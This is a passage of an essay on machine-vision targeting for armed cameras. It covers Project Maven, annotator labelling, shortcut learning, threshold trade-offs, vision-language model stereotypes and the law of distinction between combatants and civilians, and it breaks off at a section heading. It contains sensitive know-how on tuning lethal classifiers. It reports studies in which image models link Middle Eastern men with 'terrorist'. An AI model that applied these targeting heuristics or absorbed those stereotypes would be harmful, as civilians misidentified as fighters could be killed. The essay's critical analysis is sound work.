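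NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also includes the aim of turning the agency's own analysts' recorded observations into labels. An analyst who has watched a compound for weeks knows much more than a contractor looking at a still, so this should improve labels for equipment and buildings. It may help less with people, because sometimes nobody knows the correct label. Suchman cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures on 3,341 people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of these, 52 were positively identified as high-value targets and 724 were recorded as children or civilians. The other 2,565, more than three quarters, were classed as "other". If investigators could not say who these people were after their deaths, an annotator looking at the video could hardly do better.

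### Settling disagreements by vote

Annotators disagree, so engineers often show each picture to several of them and take the majority's answer as ground truth. This works well for careless mistakes. If three people each choose the right label 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. With five people it is about 94%.

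Majority voting makes labels less accurate when a type of picture misleads most annotators. Suppose each annotator recognises an armed shopkeeper as a civilian only 40% of the time. A vote among three of them then gets him right about 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent if they all follow the same instructions or have all heard that the men in this valley are insurgents. In such cases, hiring more annotators makes the label more consistent but not more accurate.

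A majority vote also discards disagreement among annotators. A man whom two annotators called a combatant and one called a civilian gets the same label as a man whom all three called a combatant. The law, however, presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. An army that wanted its labels to follow the law could require a unanimous verdict before marking anyone as a combatant. If three independent annotators each make the wrong choice 20% of the time, a majority vote would mislabel about 10% of civilians as combatants, and a unanimity rule would mislabel fewer than 1%. But the unanimity rule would also correctly label only about half of the real combatants. Engineers can postpone the choice between the two rules by storing the split itself, as "two out of three", and training the model to reproduce it, but somebody must still decide later whether two out of three is enough to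 shoot.

The agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the programme has improved the accuracy of Maven's models to "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no figures. If the ground truth comes from a panel of people, a model exceeds human performance when it agrees with the panel more often than a single annotator does. It can do this and still reproduce all of the panel's misconceptions.

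### What the model picks up

During training, the program gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for each class, then calculates a penalty from the score for the labelled class. A common penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is that score. If the label is "combatant", a score of 0.9 for that class gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The program then adjusts millions of internal numbers slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats the process many times.

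The penalty does not depend on the reason for a label. If fighters in the training pictures usually stand in front of mud walls and civilians in front of shops, the model can lower its penalty by responding to the walls. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the label instead of on what the label names.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the effect with birds. They pasted cut-out photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds were over water and 95% of the landbirds were over land. A model trained in the normal way averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures, weighted to match the training mix, but 60% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

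An engineer who saw only the model's overall accuracy would think it could identify birds reliably. Sagawa and colleagues raised its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background above 80% with a training method that concentrates on whichever combination has the worst results. The method required them to know the background of every training picture, so someone must first suspect that the model is relying on the background. Backgrounds are easy to guess, but clothing, beards, the make of a car or the time of day at which drones usually fly are harder to list in advance. A scarf worn by most of the labelled fighters may also be worn by half the district.

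The experiment used birds on pasted backgrounds, so it can't show how often military models take shortcuts. It does show that a model with high average accuracy can still rely on one. This puts people at risk if they are rare in the training pictures, such as civilians living in the sort of place where the army usually films fighters.

### Setting the threshold

The trained model gives a score, which engineers have to turn into a yes or no for the gun. They set a threshold, such as 0.9, and treat everything that scores at or above it as a match.

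Even if the model is well calibrated on its training data, a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the man is a combatant only where combatants are as common as they were in the training pictures. If half of those pictures showed combatants, a combatant is 19 times as likely as a civilian to receive that score. In a street where 1% of people are combatants, there are 99 civilians to each combatant, so the odds that the man is a combatant are 19 to 99, a chance of about 16%.

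Raising the threshold spares civilians and misses fighters. These invented results are for one model watching a thousand people, of whom ten are fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters matched, of 10 | Civilians matched, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 2 |

Engineers can produce such a table, but somebody has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before choosing a row. If the camera only prompts a sentry to take a second look, a false alarm wastes a few seconds, and missing a fighter might be a hundred times worse. In that case, the lowest of the three thresholds is best. If missing a fighter is twenty times worse, the middle one is best.

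Suppose instead that the gun fires on a match, and that the army counts shooting a civilian as exactly as bad as missing a fighter. The highest threshold then results in nine mistakes, while switching the gun off results in ten because the army misses every fighter. If shooting a civilian is twice as bad, the mistakes at the highest threshold are equivalent to missing eleven fighters, and the army would do better to leave the gun off.

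Military planners do weigh the harm that errors would cause. Speaking to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that officials had contrasted a war at sea, where a miss hits water, with a war in a city, where it hits civilians. She told Bateman of a scenario in which commercial ships have had time to leave a section of sea and the military treats everything still there as hostile. It might then use an algorithm that can detect only that a ship is present. The model would be the same at sea and in a city, but the number of innocent people nearby and the number of mistakes commanders will accept would differ.

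Maven's first algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately, Manson told Hendrix, so the markers on the screen flickered on and off and annoyed the analysts, who soon stopped using them. If a gun worked the same way and fired on the first matching frame, a man in view for ten seconds at 25 frames a second would have 250 chances to be mistaken for a fighter. Designers can require a match over many frames, but someone has to set this threshold too.

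The user often doesn't see the score. Maven's current display draws yellow boxes round potential targets and blue ones round friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A detection that barely passed the threshold could look the same as one that passed easily. The marker's shape can also matter. Manson describes Maven's staff considering whether to use a box or a solid blob, which could hide whatever a person had on his shoulder.

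In a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, described positive identification as telling a decision-maker how confident he is that he is distinguishing a target from a noncombatant. A classifier's score for "person with rifle" does not measure that confidence, since a score of 0.99 can be correct for a policeman who is a noncombatant.

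### Maven's classes and accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Maven has moved beyond the list of 38. In May 2025 Whitworth said that its next stage would detect potential threats instead of just identifying objects (ExecutiveGov, 2025). This would require new models for "pieces of equipment or even behaviors" that the agency wanted to prioritise. He expected analysts to train them successfully, but accepted that a predicted threat would need some corroboration before anyone briefed a commander or the president on it. His caution is reasonable, because an annotator can check from a picture whether it shows a missile launcher, but would need to know what happened next to check whether it shows a threat.

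There may no longer be a single list. Defense One (2025) described an NGA project, then in testing, that lets troops build models on the ground from the data their drones and hand-held sensors are collecting. Raft (2026), a defence software company, advertises a tool that operators at US Central Command use to train and deploy their own vision models, and to update them within days, with no background in data science. The uses it lists are satellite searches, ships and enemy drones, not people. Still, a sergeant could now decide what a class means. He would know the local trucks better than an official in Virginia does, but would have less time to consider what else his examples have in common.

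The data have also grown. NGA cites millions of labels on its page and has started a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered oversight of Maven to move from NGA to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, according to Tom's Hardware. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System, the software platform that displays the detections, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

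Public figures for accuracy are few and hard to compare. According to a report carried by UAS Vision, in the first field trial, in December 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. Kraus writes that in the early Somali deployment more than half of the detections were wrong. Both could be true of the same software, since a program can find most of the real cars and also wrongly flag many rocks. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* repeats the worst recent figure, from US officials who told Bloomberg that accuracy can fall below 30% in desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape.

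A drop like that could occur because the model had learned the background along with the object, or because it had seen too few pictures of that desert. To find out which, testers would have to keep the object the same and change its surroundings, as Sagawa and colleagues did with their birds. None of these percentages is broken down by class or concerns whether a person was a combatant.

### Describing a target in words

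Vision-language models seem to avoid the need for a class list. Engineers train them on huge numbers of pictures paired with text, so a user can type a description and retrieve images that fit it. In one common design, the software converts the picture and the sentence into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. Other models write an answer to a question about the picture. An operator could type "a person about to attack" even if nobody had labelled examples for that purpose.

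People did label the examples, however, by writing the captions. A photographer's caption may say that a man was about to attack because the photographer knows that he did. Nobody writes that caption for the many men who stood the same way and didn't attack. The model can learn from such pictures how people described as attackers tend to look, perhaps running or holding something up. It will return a score for "a man about to attack" just as it will for "a red car", and a person still has to choose the threshold.

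In 2025, vision-language models also had trouble with the exceptions that a lawful definition needs, such as the "not" in "an armed man who is not surrendering". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested models on descriptions of what is absent from a picture, using about 79,000 examples. The models often did no better than chance. Extra training on millions of captions containing negations improved the results considerably, so it looks like engineers can fix this.

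Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found that these models tend to report what is usual instead of what is in the image. They altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. About 17% of the answers were right. A model with this tendency might report that a uniformed man carrying a shovel is holding a rifle. Newer models are much more capable and may have overcome both weaknesses.

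Better models would not settle what "about to attack" means. One officer may picture a man raising a rifle, another a man who ignores a shout and keeps walking quickly towards the gate. They could type the same words, get the same matches and never find out that they disagree. A fixed class at least has labelling instructions that an investigator could ask for, while a typed description has none. Because the description sounds like a legal test, a commander may also assume that the software is applying one.

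Words can also make a definition clearer. An officer could type "a person pointing a long gun at the post, not in police uniform, hands not raised". Anyone can read that rule, argue about it and change it in a minute, whereas changing a class list could mean relabelling thousands of pictures. The rule is the old target profile written out in full, so readers can see which proxies for a threat it uses. Testers would need to try it on pictures of policemen, hunters and men with broken arms before anyone connected it to a gun, and again after every edit.

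## The armed-soldier image as a stereotype

An officer who types "enemy soldier" into a vision-language model probably pictures a grown man in camouflage and a helmet, standing with his feet apart and a rifle across his chest. The labellers, engineers and photographers whose work went into the model may well share this image. It is a visual stereotype, a typical picture that stands for a whole category even though members of the category need not look like it. A man becomes an enemy soldier by joining an army, and he remains one when he is out of uniform and unarmed.

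People easily confuse a stereotype with a proxy. An engineer who programs a camera to look for long guns because it cannot detect hostility has chosen a proxy, and can name, test and replace it. A stereotype usually has no author, and people can rely on one without noticing.

A statistical correlation describes how often two things occur together. Anyone could confirm by counting that most soldiers in most armies are men, but they could not conclude from this that a man at a bus stop is a soldier or that the woman beside him is a civilian.

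Prejudice is an attitude towards people. A sentry who suspects every bearded man because he despises the local people is prejudiced, whether or not he has a mental image of what a fighter looks like. An annotator who bears no ill will towards anyone can still label a hunter in a camouflage jacket "soldier" because the hunter looks like one.

The armed-soldier image has five main parts, and each can mislead in both directions.

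| Part | A lawful target without it | A protected person with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Soldier in a borrowed tracksuit | Army medic |
| Helmet | Lorry driver in an army cap | War reporter |
| Long gun | Soldier operating a radio | Shopkeeper with a shotgun |
| Braced stance | Soldier asleep in his bunk | Hunter taking aim at a duck |
| Adult male body | Woman commanding a tank | Most of the men in any town |

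Only the uniform and the openly carried gun have much basis in law. Recruiters, drill sergeants and photographers supplied most of the rest.

### The uniform in law and history

Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, irregular fighters qualify as prisoners of war only if, among other things, they wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance and carry their arms openly. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack. Parsa's *Targeting in International Law* (2024) examines how these rules came to depend on the uniform.

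Neither treaty defines a uniform. ICRC commentators thought a cap or an armlet could be enough if all members wore it in a standard way. An Israeli military court in Ramallah took a similar view in the Kassem case. It accepted the mottled caps and green clothes of members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine as distinctive because people in the area did not usually dress like that.

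The legal test is therefore contrast with everybody else in the area. A camera trained to detect helmets and full camouflage would probably have missed the men in the Kassem case, while training it to detect green clothes would make it useless in a town where the farmers wear them.

The Protocol also makes an exception for fighters who cannot distinguish themselves because of the nature of the hostilities. They remain combatants if they carry their arms openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for one. The ICRC reads the exception as covering only wars of national liberation, such as a guerrilla war against an occupier. In those wars, an openly carried gun can distinguish a fighter in place of a uniform, which is the closest the law comes to the profile "person carrying a long gun". But the exception only sets out what fighters must do to keep their status, so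 carrying a gun openly does not by itself make someone a fighter.

The soldier's stance also has a history. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, Parsa describes how rulers once depended on mercenaries and private armies, and looked for men who were already strong and brave. By the late eighteenth century, states had learned to make soldiers out of ordinary men. Drill corrected their posture until the new stance became a habit, and identical clothes showed that they belonged to the state. It was only later that lawyers came to rely on the uniform to tell combatants from civilians.

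Armies also used this image to attract recruits. Parsa recounts Jane Tynan's research on British khaki in the First World War, when recruiting posters showed men in uniform as brave, patriotic and attractive. So many men volunteered that the army ran out of khaki and issued ill-fitting clothes in other colours, which meant that many soldiers did not look like the men on the posters. Recruitment and morale suffered, and the matter reached Parliament.

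Parsa goes further and argues that the uniform, more than the legal text, creates the category of lawful target. In one of the book's examples, a soldier shoots from a distance and hits civilians who have put on enemy uniforms to keep warm. Parsa finds nothing unlawful in the shooting. The example shows how heavily soldiers rely on clothes, but a simpler reading is that the civilians were never lawful targets and the law excuses the soldier's reasonable mistake. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol takes a similar approach to journalists. A journalist who dresses too much like a soldier may lose protection in practice but keeps the right to it.

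Armies also design uniforms to hide the wearer. Camouflage is legal, even though uniforms matter in law because they make soldiers recognisable. A jacket that identifies a man as a soldier at twenty metres can make him hard to see at two hundred, where a sentry gun might first have to classify him.

### Iconic photographs

In 2014 Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues published COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that engineers have widely used to train and test object detectors. They had noticed that searching Google or Bing for a single category tends to return what they called iconic images, with one large object in the middle, seen from its usual angle. To find cluttered scenes, they instead searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of things, such as a dog and a car. COCO has a class for people but none for soldiers or guns, so anyone who needs those has to find pictures elsewhere.

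A search for "soldier" is likely to have the fault that Lin and colleagues noticed. The best matches will be portraits, parades and posed patrols, because picture editors choose images that readers understand at a glance. A camera on a wall films people from above, half hidden by a parked car or with their backs turned. A model trained mostly on portraits will have had few examples of soldiers doing everyday things, such as carrying shopping.

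Official archives can also narrow the image of the soldier. University of Zurich's *False heroes* describes how the Pentagon flagged 26,000 photos for deletion from US military websites in March 2025. They included photos of people who did not fit the ideal of a white, male, heterosexual soldier, such as Black servicemen in the Second World War. It is unknown whether this has affected any training set, but a contractor who collects pictures of soldiers from those sites would now find fewer that depart from that ideal.

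Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that software trained on military records could learn to treat being male as a sign of being a combatant, because men have filled most combat roles. Testers could easily check this prediction by showing the software the same street twice, once with a man holding a rifle and once with a woman holding it in the same way.

A soldier looking at the screen would have trouble noticing such a bias, because a yellow box around a man looks equally factual whether the software responded to his rifle or to his beard. In *Military techno-vision*, Saugmann (2019) argues that the way people talk about military imaging makes it seem to produce facts neutrally, even though all seeing depends on learned associations.

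### Men of military age

The adult male body is the least informative part of the armed-soldier image, because almost every town is full of men. Yet Moyes recalled that American assessments of drone strikes were said to let analysts presume that dead men of "military age" had been combatants. Counting the dead this way makes strikes appear to hit mostly combatants, even if many of the men were civilians.

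As Sari noted, the US Defense Department's law of war manual rejects the inference as a ground for attack. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published by the American Society of International Law, describes how the text changed. In the 2015 edition, the department denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians, arguing that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might discourage defenders from keeping their forces apart from civilians. Scholars and politicians objected, and in July 2023 the department reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates that he is a lawful target. Age and gender may be relevant, but the mere fact that someone is a military-aged male is "speculative and insufficient".

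Age and sex can be relevant to whether someone is a fighter and still prove very little. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 25,000 men of military age and 500 fighters, 480 of whom are men of that age. Learning that somebody is a man of military age raises the chance that he is a fighter from 0.5% to about 1.9%. The stereotype feels much more reliable than that because 96% of the fighters fit it. But a sentry needs to know how many of the people who fit it are fighters, and here more than 98% are not.

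The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. Commanders may attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith, on the information available and after feasible precautions. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced the update, it stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". This latitude is workable for a person, who can have an honest belief about a target. With a camera, whoever sets the threshold decides in advance how much doubt is acceptable for everyone who will walk past.

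The 2023 edition also refers to practices that reduce the mental biases behind misidentification, such as those in the department's 2022 plan for limiting civilian harm. According to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since dismantled the civilian protection mission that grew out of the plan. The mission included placing advisers in regional commands. A Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica that the department still considers civilians in every phase of planning. The rule about military-aged males does not depend on those advisers, but commanders have less help in applying it.

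### What image models draw and recognise

Most measurements of visual stereotypes come from image generators, programs that draw a picture from a written prompt. An armed camera would not use one, but engineers train generators on huge numbers of captioned pictures, much as they train vision-language models, so the drawings give some idea of what such a model has learned to associate with a word. An armed camera could inherit both kinds of bias that Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) distinguish: representational bias, which concerns how often a group appears, and presentational bias, which concerns how the pictures portray it.

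The most relevant result concerns the word "terrorist". Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, gave two generators prompts on 160 topics and produced more than 50 images for each, about 16,000 in all. People then labelled the apparent sex, race, age and build of the figures. For "terrorist", every figure was male. The older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, drew 98% of them as Middle Eastern. The newer one, Flux-1, drew 67% as Middle Eastern and the rest as white. (Porikli and Porikli write that both models exceeded 90%, but their own table contradicts this.)

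They also collected 8,000 pictures from Google with the same prompts. These were less racially skewed for most kinds of prompt, although men still dominated the pictures for negative traits, actions and emotions. The generators may therefore be exaggerating the stereotypes in their training data, though search results are only a rough guide to what that data contains.

Porikli and Porikli report no figure for "soldier" or "fighter". Firefighters are a reasonable comparison, since they also wear helmets and uniforms and are mostly men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, using five gender-neutral wordings for each occupation, and used software to classify the faces. Depending on the model, 94% to 100% of the firefighters were male, which is close to the 92% in the American workforce.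 The models were much less accurate for scientists, showing men in 82% to 99% of the images, although 48% of American scientists are women.

If image generators treat soldiers as they treat firefighters, they draw almost only men, which would be close to the truth for many armies. The danger is that a recognition model might get the exceptions wrong, failing to recognise a woman in uniform as a soldier or mistaking a man in a work jacket for one.

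The male share of all images was about 77% in the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, rose to 81% in the third and fell to 70% in the fourth. The share of men in an occupation typically varied by about 13 percentage points between the five phrasings in the newest model, up from about 10 in the oldest. Two officers who type slightly different descriptions of the same enemy could likewise get different sets of people.

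Other companies' models have the same tendency. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) examined 965 images and found men in 93% of those for stereotypically male professions, 68% for professions with no stereotype, and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites an audit in which generators produced violent images more readily with male subjects than female ones.

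Dress follows a similar pattern. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities. The models dressed 28.4% of the people in traditional clothes, which were sometimes impractical for the activity, and did so disproportionately for people from the Middle East and Africa. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional dress. A model that has learned these associations could connect a robe with a region, and the region with terrorism, even when the picture shows no weapon.

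In *Generic visuality of war?*, Makhortykh (2025) studied how image generators depict Russia's war against Ukraine. The depictions differed between models and even between images from the same model, but some patterns recurred. Makhortykh thinks these patterns could make depictions of war more alike.

Studies of recognition are older but closer to what an armed camera does. Several examined CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that CLIP associated Middle Eastern people most strongly with the word "terrorist", Black people with "felon", and white people with "psychopath". *MultiModal Bias* (2023) had CLIP choose the 15 best-fitting words for groups of images, and the choices for Islam and Judaism included "terrorist" and "extremist". According to the *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language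 Models* (2023), other researchers found that CLIP put pictures of men into classes such as "thief" and "suspicious person" more often than it did pictures of women.

These tests ranked words from lists the researchers supplied, so one word always came top, even if every word fit badly. They don't show that CLIP would give an ordinary man in Baghdad a high enough score for "terrorist" to pass a strict threshold. Newer models may also do better, and a military detector whose only labels are "person" and "rifle" can't label anyone a terrorist. The risk is greatest when an operator can type any description.

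The result also depends on which word the operator types. The typical picture of a soldier includes a uniform, whereas image generators' pictures of a terrorist are most consistent in sex and apparent ethnicity. An army fighting an enemy without uniforms has more reason to type "terrorist" or "militant" than "soldier", and a model is most likely to pick people by their looks when given those words.

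### When the image is a fair guide

Between two uniformed armies, the armed-soldier image is a fairly good guide to who is a fighter, and it protects people who do not match it. Gary Solis, a scholar of the law of war whom Parsa quotes, argues that civilians are in danger unless they can be clearly distinguished from combatants who fight openly. A soldier who expects enemies to look like soldiers can leave everyone else alone. If fighters dress as civilians, a frightened sentry may mistake any civilian for a fighter.

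Treaty law also gives soldiers reasons to match the image, which helps keep the stereotype accurate. A soldier who fights in uniform may lawfully kill enemy combatants, and if they capture him, he becomes a prisoner of war. A soldier who attacks while dressed as a civilian risks prosecution for perfidy, the crime of abusing an enemy's trust in protected status.

Recognizing soldiers by their uniforms works only if both sides have uniforms and wear them when they fight. Maddocks points out that domestic law gives a state's soldiers their status, whereas members of an armed group have no equivalent formal status and may wear nothing that marks them out. The method also depends on civilians dressing differently from soldiers, and they may not in a cold winter when army coats are the warmest ones for sale. Finally, the camera must be able to make out the uniform through dust and despite camouflage,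 at the distance where it has to decide.

Even then, somebody has to check for medics, the wounded and people surrendering before the gun fires. Designers should also leave out the parts of the armed-soldier image that have no basis in law. Adding "adult male" to "enemy uniform" would mainly make the camera miss women in uniform.

The image of the armed soldier is safer for ruling targets out than for selecting them. A gun that could never fire at a person without an enemy uniform would spare nearly all civilians, as long as the software recognised uniforms well, but it would not fire at any disguised fighters. A gun that fired at every enemy uniform would also fail to target disguised fighters, and it would shoot medics and surrendering soldiers.

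Any gun that targets people in uniform gives soldiers a new reason not to wear one. In a state's army, discipline and the fear of losing prisoner-of-war status discourage this. A member of an armed group who expects to be tried as a criminal if caught, whatever he wears, has much less to lose by fighting in civilian clothes.

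## Fighters who do not look like soldiers

In a city where an armed group is fighting the government, most fighters dress like their neighbours, many of whom own guns. An armed camera that looks for the image of an armed soldier sorts the people in the street by whether they match it. Whether soldiers may lawfully attack a person at that moment is a separate question, so each person falls into one of four groups.

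| | Lawful target | Protected from attack |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the armed-soldier image | Enemy soldier in uniform, patrolling with a rifle | Farmer, bank guard or police officer with a rifle; enemy soldier who is surrendering |
| Does not match it | Fighter in jeans with no visible weapon | Passer-by carrying shopping |

A camera that fired on every match would correctly shoot the patrolling soldier and not the passer-by. It would also make two errors, shooting the farmer and failing to shoot the fighter in jeans.

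A person's legal status can also change while their clothes stay the same. Police officers are normally civilians, but the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities notes that a state can incorporate an armed police unit into its armed forces. The unit's members then become lawful targets in the same uniforms as before. A soldier who leaves the army becomes a civilian, even if he still wears his army jacket.

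### Who belongs to an armed group

A fighter does not become a civilian by taking off his uniform. In a war between states, the guidance counts irregular fighters as part of their side's armed forces even if they do not qualify for prisoner-of-war status, because otherwise they would gain protection by hiding among civilians.

Membership of a group that belongs to no state is harder to establish. Some members volunteer, others join under pressure, and others follow their clan. The ICRC rejects family ties and loose affiliation as tests, since soldiers could easily get them wrong or abuse them. It counts someone as a member of the group's armed forces only if his lasting role in the group includes taking a direct part in hostilities, which its guidance calls a "continuous combat function".

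That role covers people who plan or command attacks as well as those who carry them out. It can also cover a recruit who has finished training and received a weapon but has not yet fought. It excludes recruiters, fundraisers, propagandists and people who smuggle or make weapons outside any particular operation. They remain civilians unless they also fight.

A person's role determines how long he is a lawful target. A member with a continuous combat function remains a lawful target for as long as he keeps that function. A civilian who joins in occasionally loses protection only during each act, including the preparations and the journey there and back. The journey back ends when he has put away or hidden his weapon and moved on to another activity. Lawyers call this the "revolving door" of protection. The guidance defends it as a way of preventing attacks on civilians who pose no military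 threat at the time.

Suppose two brothers shoot at a patrol at dawn, hide their rifles and sit down to breakfast. The elder fights for the group permanently, while the younger joined only for this attack. Soldiers may attack the elder while he eats. They may arrest the younger and put him on trial, but they may no longer attack him. A camera in the kitchen would show two unarmed men eating, with nothing to indicate which of them may be attacked.

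If a bullet had knocked the elder brother unconscious at dawn, he would have been protected from attack at once, even with his rifle still beside him. Such a change can take seconds, but a commander may have switched on the gun hours earlier.

Lawyers dispute the idea of a continuous combat function. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts it with the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which lets soldiers attack anyone who is formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group. That can include people who do for the group what a clerk or driver does for an army. In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court instead classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that a man who has made such a group his "home" and commits a chain of attacks loses protection for the whole chain, because his rest between attacks is preparation for the next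 one.

The ICRC's test has the awkward result that soldiers may attack a cook in a state's army but not one who does the same work for an armed group. One defence of the test is that a state's cook wears a uniform and appears on an official list, whereas a broader test for armed groups could expose anyone who drives, feeds or shelters a fighter to attack. The American and Israeli approaches would not make fighters much easier for a camera to identify, because they too depend on what a person has been doing for weeks or months.

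### Taking part without a weapon

A fighter in jeans may have a pistol in his bag, and some people take a direct part in hostilities without carrying a weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a lookout during an ambush, who is a lawful target even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. People who mark targets or pass tactical intelligence to the attackers are also lawful targets.

Civilian lorry drivers can differ in whether they are protected from attack, even when their lorries look the same to a camera overhead. A civilian who delivers ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, which removes that protection. One who drives it from a factory to a port is not, although soldiers may attack the lorry itself if his likely death would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A driver who does not know that there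 is a remote-controlled bomb in the back also stays protected.

The experts whom the ICRC consulted could not settle every case. They discussed a woman who hid two gunmen behind her robe while they fired. Under the guidance, civilians who deliberately obstruct troops on the ground could be taking a direct part in hostilities, but the experts did not agree on when voluntary human shields do so. They also disagreed about people who build homemade bombs for an armed group. An annotator has no reliable label for a case if specialists with years to discuss it cannot agree.

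### The argument against judging by appearance

Critics of armed cameras can draw on these rules to make an argument with three premises.

1. Whether soldiers may attack a person depends on his status, conduct and intent.
2. A camera records appearance and movement.
3. In cities with non-state fighters, appearance is a poor guide to status.

They conclude that a profile that relies on appearance will often be wrong in such cities, either matching protected people or missing fighters.

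The first premise closely follows the ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons. In its example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, whether soldiers may shoot him seems to depend on his motive.

The ICRC's older guidance is more careful, because it bases the link to the conflict, or belligerent nexus, on the act's objective purpose rather than the state of mind of every participant. Civilians forced to take part can therefore lose protection, and so can children. The experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine motives during an operation and so cannot base "split second" decisions on them.

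Soldiers who see the thief therefore need facts that show what the theft is for, such as an enemy fighter waiting for him in a van, but they do not need to know what he is thinking. The first premise would be more accurate if it replaced "intent" with "the purpose of the act, as the circumstances show it". This helps the designer because sensors can sometimes detect circumstances, although a camera on the wall of the base would not detect a van parked two streets away. Under the guidance, the thief is presumed to be protected while his purpose remains in doubt.

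### Context and code

The second premise is true of a single picture, but a soldier's eyes also record only appearance and movement. The difference between soldiers and machines must therefore lie in what each can do with that information.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has long studied how people interact with intelligent machines, told a UN meeting of experts that soldiers need situational awareness to apply the rule, and that nobody can translate this awareness into code (Suchman, 2016, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*). A military rule leaves much unsaid, and a trained soldier works out what it requires in each situation. She considers this vagueness useful, since nobody can list in advance everything that a patrol will meet. A machine's designers, however, must specify exactly when it should act, and the law contains no description of a civilian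 that they could turn into a recognition program. As Suchman reads them, the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the First Additional Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

Suchman said she based her argument on evidence about what machines could do, not on principle, and part of it is weaker now than in 2016 because machines have improved. Engineers can now train a model on examples instead of writing out every condition, and the best models can describe a street scene in some detail.

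The negative definition of a civilian is also less of an obstacle than she suggests. Sari recommends that attackers first ask whether a person or object is a lawful target. A camera could likewise be programmed to leave alone anyone it could not positively identify as a lawful target. It would then need a description of a fighter instead of a civilian, but a "continuous combat function" is no easier to recognise in a picture than civilian status.

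Suchman's argument is stronger where the picture lacks the necessary information. No model, however capable, can be used to identify who will receive a crate from a picture of a man carrying it. A guard watching the same screen could not tell either, but he could telephone the base, shout to the man or send someone to follow him.

She also uses a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a shield against nuclear missiles. Simulated tests can show that software meets its specification, but they cannot guarantee that it will be reliable in real conditions. An armed camera might pass every test for recognising rifles and still mistake wedding guests firing into the air for fighters.

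Some defenders of these systems answer that longer observation can supply the missing context, and the law gives them some support. Under the ICRC's guidance, soldiers may infer a continuous combat function from "conclusive behaviour", such as repeatedly taking part in attacks for the same group. A month of footage showing the elder brother leaving with his rifle every morning would be better evidence of his role than a soldier's first sight of him. Intercepted radio messages or an informant could add to it. The second premise is therefore more accurate for a single camera than for a whole surveillance network.

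Longer observation helps only if the system keeps track of the same man. A month of footage of the elder brother does not help if the man who comes out of the door today is his cousin. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object under attack, not to a category. An army that knows rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check that the vehicle in front of it is a launcher and not a lorry. According to Sari, Norway's military manual requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

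More data can also lead to more stereotyping. Suchman mentions "signature strikes", in which American analysts looked for patterns of behaviour they considered typical of terrorists. She objects that this replaces intelligence about people with assumptions made beforehand. A man who visits a suspected house every Friday could be a fighter or the owner's son-in-law, and watching him for another ten weeks would not necessarily show which.

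Extra time is most useful for planned attacks on people whom an army already suspects. A sentry gun must respond to whoever comes round the corner. The attacker may be a stranger who arrived that morning, and the gun can collect less data on a stranger than on the people who live in the street.

### How well appearance tracks status

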